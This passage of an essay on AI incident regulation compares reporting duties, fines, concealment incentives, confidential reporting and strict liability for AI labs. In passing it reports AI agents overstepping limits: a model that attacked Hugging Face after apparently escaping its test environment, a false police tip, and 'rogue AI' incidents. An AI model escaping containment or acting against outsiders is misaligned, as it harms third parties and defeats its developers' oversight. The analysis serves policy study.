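In the third row, the events of 2026 strongly favour rules. Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it until OpenAI came forward, and two of the organisations affected by the incidents Anthropic reported in July had not noticed them. None of these victims could have sued the right company without help from the lab responsible.

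The usual answer is to combine liability with regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both is generally better than using either alone, because each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. In the model, regulators make mistakes because they lack information, and liability alone leads companies to take too little care because they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Market losses can give companies another reason to take care, but they fail in some of the same cases as lawsuits, because customers can't react to harm they don't know about and shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth.

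### What labs now have to report

Rules could at least ensure that someone outside a lab learns about its failures. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and its voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply.

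| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | critical safety incidents | critical safety incidents | serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches and harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for the other serious harms listed |
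| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office and national authorities |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists serious harm caused by tampering with a model, a catastrophic risk that materializes, a loss of control that causes injury or major property damage, and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. The false police tip would probably not count, since it hurt nobody and was not obviously an attempt to evade safeguards. The breach of Hugging Face might count under the last category, depending on how officials interpret the models' escape from their test environment.

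A report can also be very short. According to Counsel Stack, California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. IRMI gives the same four items for New York, and neither list includes the cause of the failure.

Investors will see little of what AI developers report to governments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law, although the state may share them with its legislature and governor, other state agencies and the federal government. Developers also confidentially submit their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the text of the law published by the California Legislature. Reports under the EU code go only to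 officials, according to The Next Web.

New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out. But the RAISE Act gives private individuals no right to sue, so a victim who learned of a failure late would have to rely on the state to enforce the law. Davis Polk adds that New York officials may accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own.

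Illinois has gone furthest in checking what labs report. Its SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires developers to report significant safety incidents and gives employees confidential ways to raise concerns. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts later, according to Wilson Sonsini.

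Federal policy has relied on voluntary commitments, though Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, writes that labs had reason to expect restrictions on their products if they refused. After Anthropic's October report, the White House told the company and other leading labs to disclose any known "rogue AI" incidents immediately and help repair the damage. Kahn considers this the closest the administration had come to a mandate. The instruction seems broader than the state laws because it covers any known rogue AI incident, not only those that meet a statutory definition, but it is easier to withdraw or ignore than a statute.

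### A $1 million fine and a 1% fall

The state fines look trivial next to even a small fall in the share price. A 1% fall in Anthropic's value on 4 December would have been $22 billion, or 22,000 times the maximum fine for a first violation in California or New York. Even a one-in-20,000 chance of that fall is a larger expected loss for shareholders than a certain fine.

But nobody has shown that an agent failure would cost Anthropic 1% of its value. If labs resemble polluters, their market value will fall by roughly what the law makes them pay, and a $1 million fine will add only about $1 million to the loss. Low fines would then weaken market discipline as well as the law. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual sales is much larger, at about $1.05 billion for a lab with $35 billion in sales.

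A fine for hiding a failure has to be larger still, because the lab may never be caught. With D, C and p again standing for the loss from disclosure, the loss from exposure and the chance of exposure, a fine F for concealment makes silence unprofitable only if

F > D ÷ p − C

For a lab worth $100 billion with the losses in the cyberattack study, D is $720 million and C is $3.56 billion. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the fine has to exceed $10.8 billion. If the lab were valued at 40 times its annual sales, as Anthropic was in late November, its sales would be $2.5 billion and the EU's maximum fine would be $75 million.

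Better detection would be more practical. With no fine, raising the chance of exposure from 5% to just over 20% would have the same effect as the $10.8 billion fine. Illinois's audits and whistleblower protections may therefore do more to discourage concealment than its financial penalties. California and New York also let members of the public report incidents, which could help when victims or outside researchers find evidence first.

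Heavy penalties for concealment, like a duty to report, could discourage labs from looking for failures. Regulators would also have to prove when a lab learned of a failure, which is difficult if the evidence is mostly in the lab's own records. Requiring labs to keep those records and search them regularly for failures would help with both problems, but it would take more detailed regulation.

### Confidential reports

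Officials can also encourage honesty by reducing the penalties for admitting mistakes. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report errors and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System without fear of discipline, except in cases of gross negligence. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) cites research that credits the system with contributing to a 95% fall in deaths in commercial aviation over two decades. How much the reports contributed is unclear, because aircraft and training also improved.

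The comparison with AI labs is imperfect. A pilot who reports a mistake mainly fears being punished, which the system can prevent. A lab also worries about customers, investors and lawsuits, so immunity from regulatory penalties would remove only some of its reasons to stay silent. Keeping reports confidential would remove more of those reasons and bring in more reports, but it would weaken whatever discipline the market provides, because investors would lack the information they need to punish carelessness.

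Gupta and colleagues write that banks report AI failures to their regulators, but that the details rarely reach the public. They propose a partly public database in which regulators describe serious trading failures in percentages and leave out the dates, so that readers can see patterns without learning a firm's secrets. They have tested the idea only on 2,999 synthetic incidents. Such a database could show how common certain failures are, but nobody could run an event study without dates, and customers could not avoid the worst companies without names.

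A better compromise would be to keep near misses confidential and publish failures that affect outsiders. Under such a rule, the wiki and the false police tip would have become public, while OpenAI could have reported many of its training problems privately. But labs might describe real failures as near misses. OpenAI classified the wiki as misalignment rather than a security incident, though either label was defensible.

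An independent severity grade, like the hazard classes for recalled meat, could reduce such disputes and reassure investors about minor failures. Officials can grade meat because they know what *Listeria* does to people, but the severity of an AI incident can be unclear. An agent that escapes from a test without doing harm, for example, could be a trivial case or a warning of something much worse. Graders who counted only actual harm would call it trivial, and if they counted potential harm, the grade would depend heavily on their opinion of the technology.

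Outside assessors can supply that opinion and check whether a lab has left anything out. They need enough access to do this well, but labs have good reasons to protect their security and trade secrets. An assessor that depends on a lab for money or access may also hesitate to criticise it. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, depended on its reputation for credibility, but that did not prevent the scandal. Karpoff expected companies to respond by paying for better audits. A regulator could go further by choosing the assessor or requiring assessors to report serious disagreements with the lab.

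### Making labs pay for the harm

Under strict liability, the lab in the earlier example would have to pay strangers for the full $1 billion of damage even if it had been careful, so its costs would match those in the third column of the table. Spending $20 million on tests would then be its best choice even if no customer left. Shavell states the general rule as minimising

x + p(x) × h

where x is spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm.

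Under the more common negligence rule, the lab would pay only if a court found that it had taken too little care. The court would need to know that $20 million was the right amount to spend on tests, which is hard to judge for a new technology. A lab that met the standard would also pay nothing for the remaining 5% risk, so it would have too little reason to limit how many agents it ran. Strict liability avoids both problems, because the court only has to establish that the lab's agent caused the harm and how much harm it did.

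Proving even that could be difficult when an agent leaves few traces. Shavell proposes raising damages when companies often escape liability. If victims can identify the responsible lab in only one case out of five, a lab that is caught should pay five times the harm, or $5 billion in the example. It would then pay an average of $1 billion per incident, which equals the harm.

Strict liability could also discourage voluntary disclosure, because a lab that tells a victim about damage the victim has not noticed invites a claim. The problem would be smaller if labs paid ordinary damages for harm they disclosed and several times as much for harm they concealed.

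Kahn also lists the objections that strict liability might not work, could restrict open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The open-source concern is easy to understand, since a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't control how people use it or charge them for the risk. The last objection is more speculative. A lab that has to pay for its customers' accidents might prefer to run the service itself so it can supervise the agents.

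Labs could buy insurance against these claims. An insurer that can see how careful a lab is can charge safer labs less, so a lab saves money as soon as it reduces its risk. The premium then provides much of the incentive that the share price provides in theory, but with less noise. Airlines' insurers adjusted premiums in this way after crashes that were the airline's fault. Insurers might also be able to read incident reports that labs would not want to publish, which would preserve some market discipline even under a confidential reporting system.

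If insurers can't observe a lab's care, full cover makes the problem worse, because the lab no longer bears the cost of its mistakes. Shavell explains that insurers usually respond by covering only part of the loss. Insurers also have little data for pricing agent failures, and a single fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. A law that required insurance might therefore keep smaller developers out of the market, or set the minimum cover too low to matter.

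The largest risks may be uninsurable, as Anthropic has warned its investors. Premiums, damages and share prices would all understate a catastrophic loss, so the case for pre-release safety rules does not depend on how well markets punish smaller failures.
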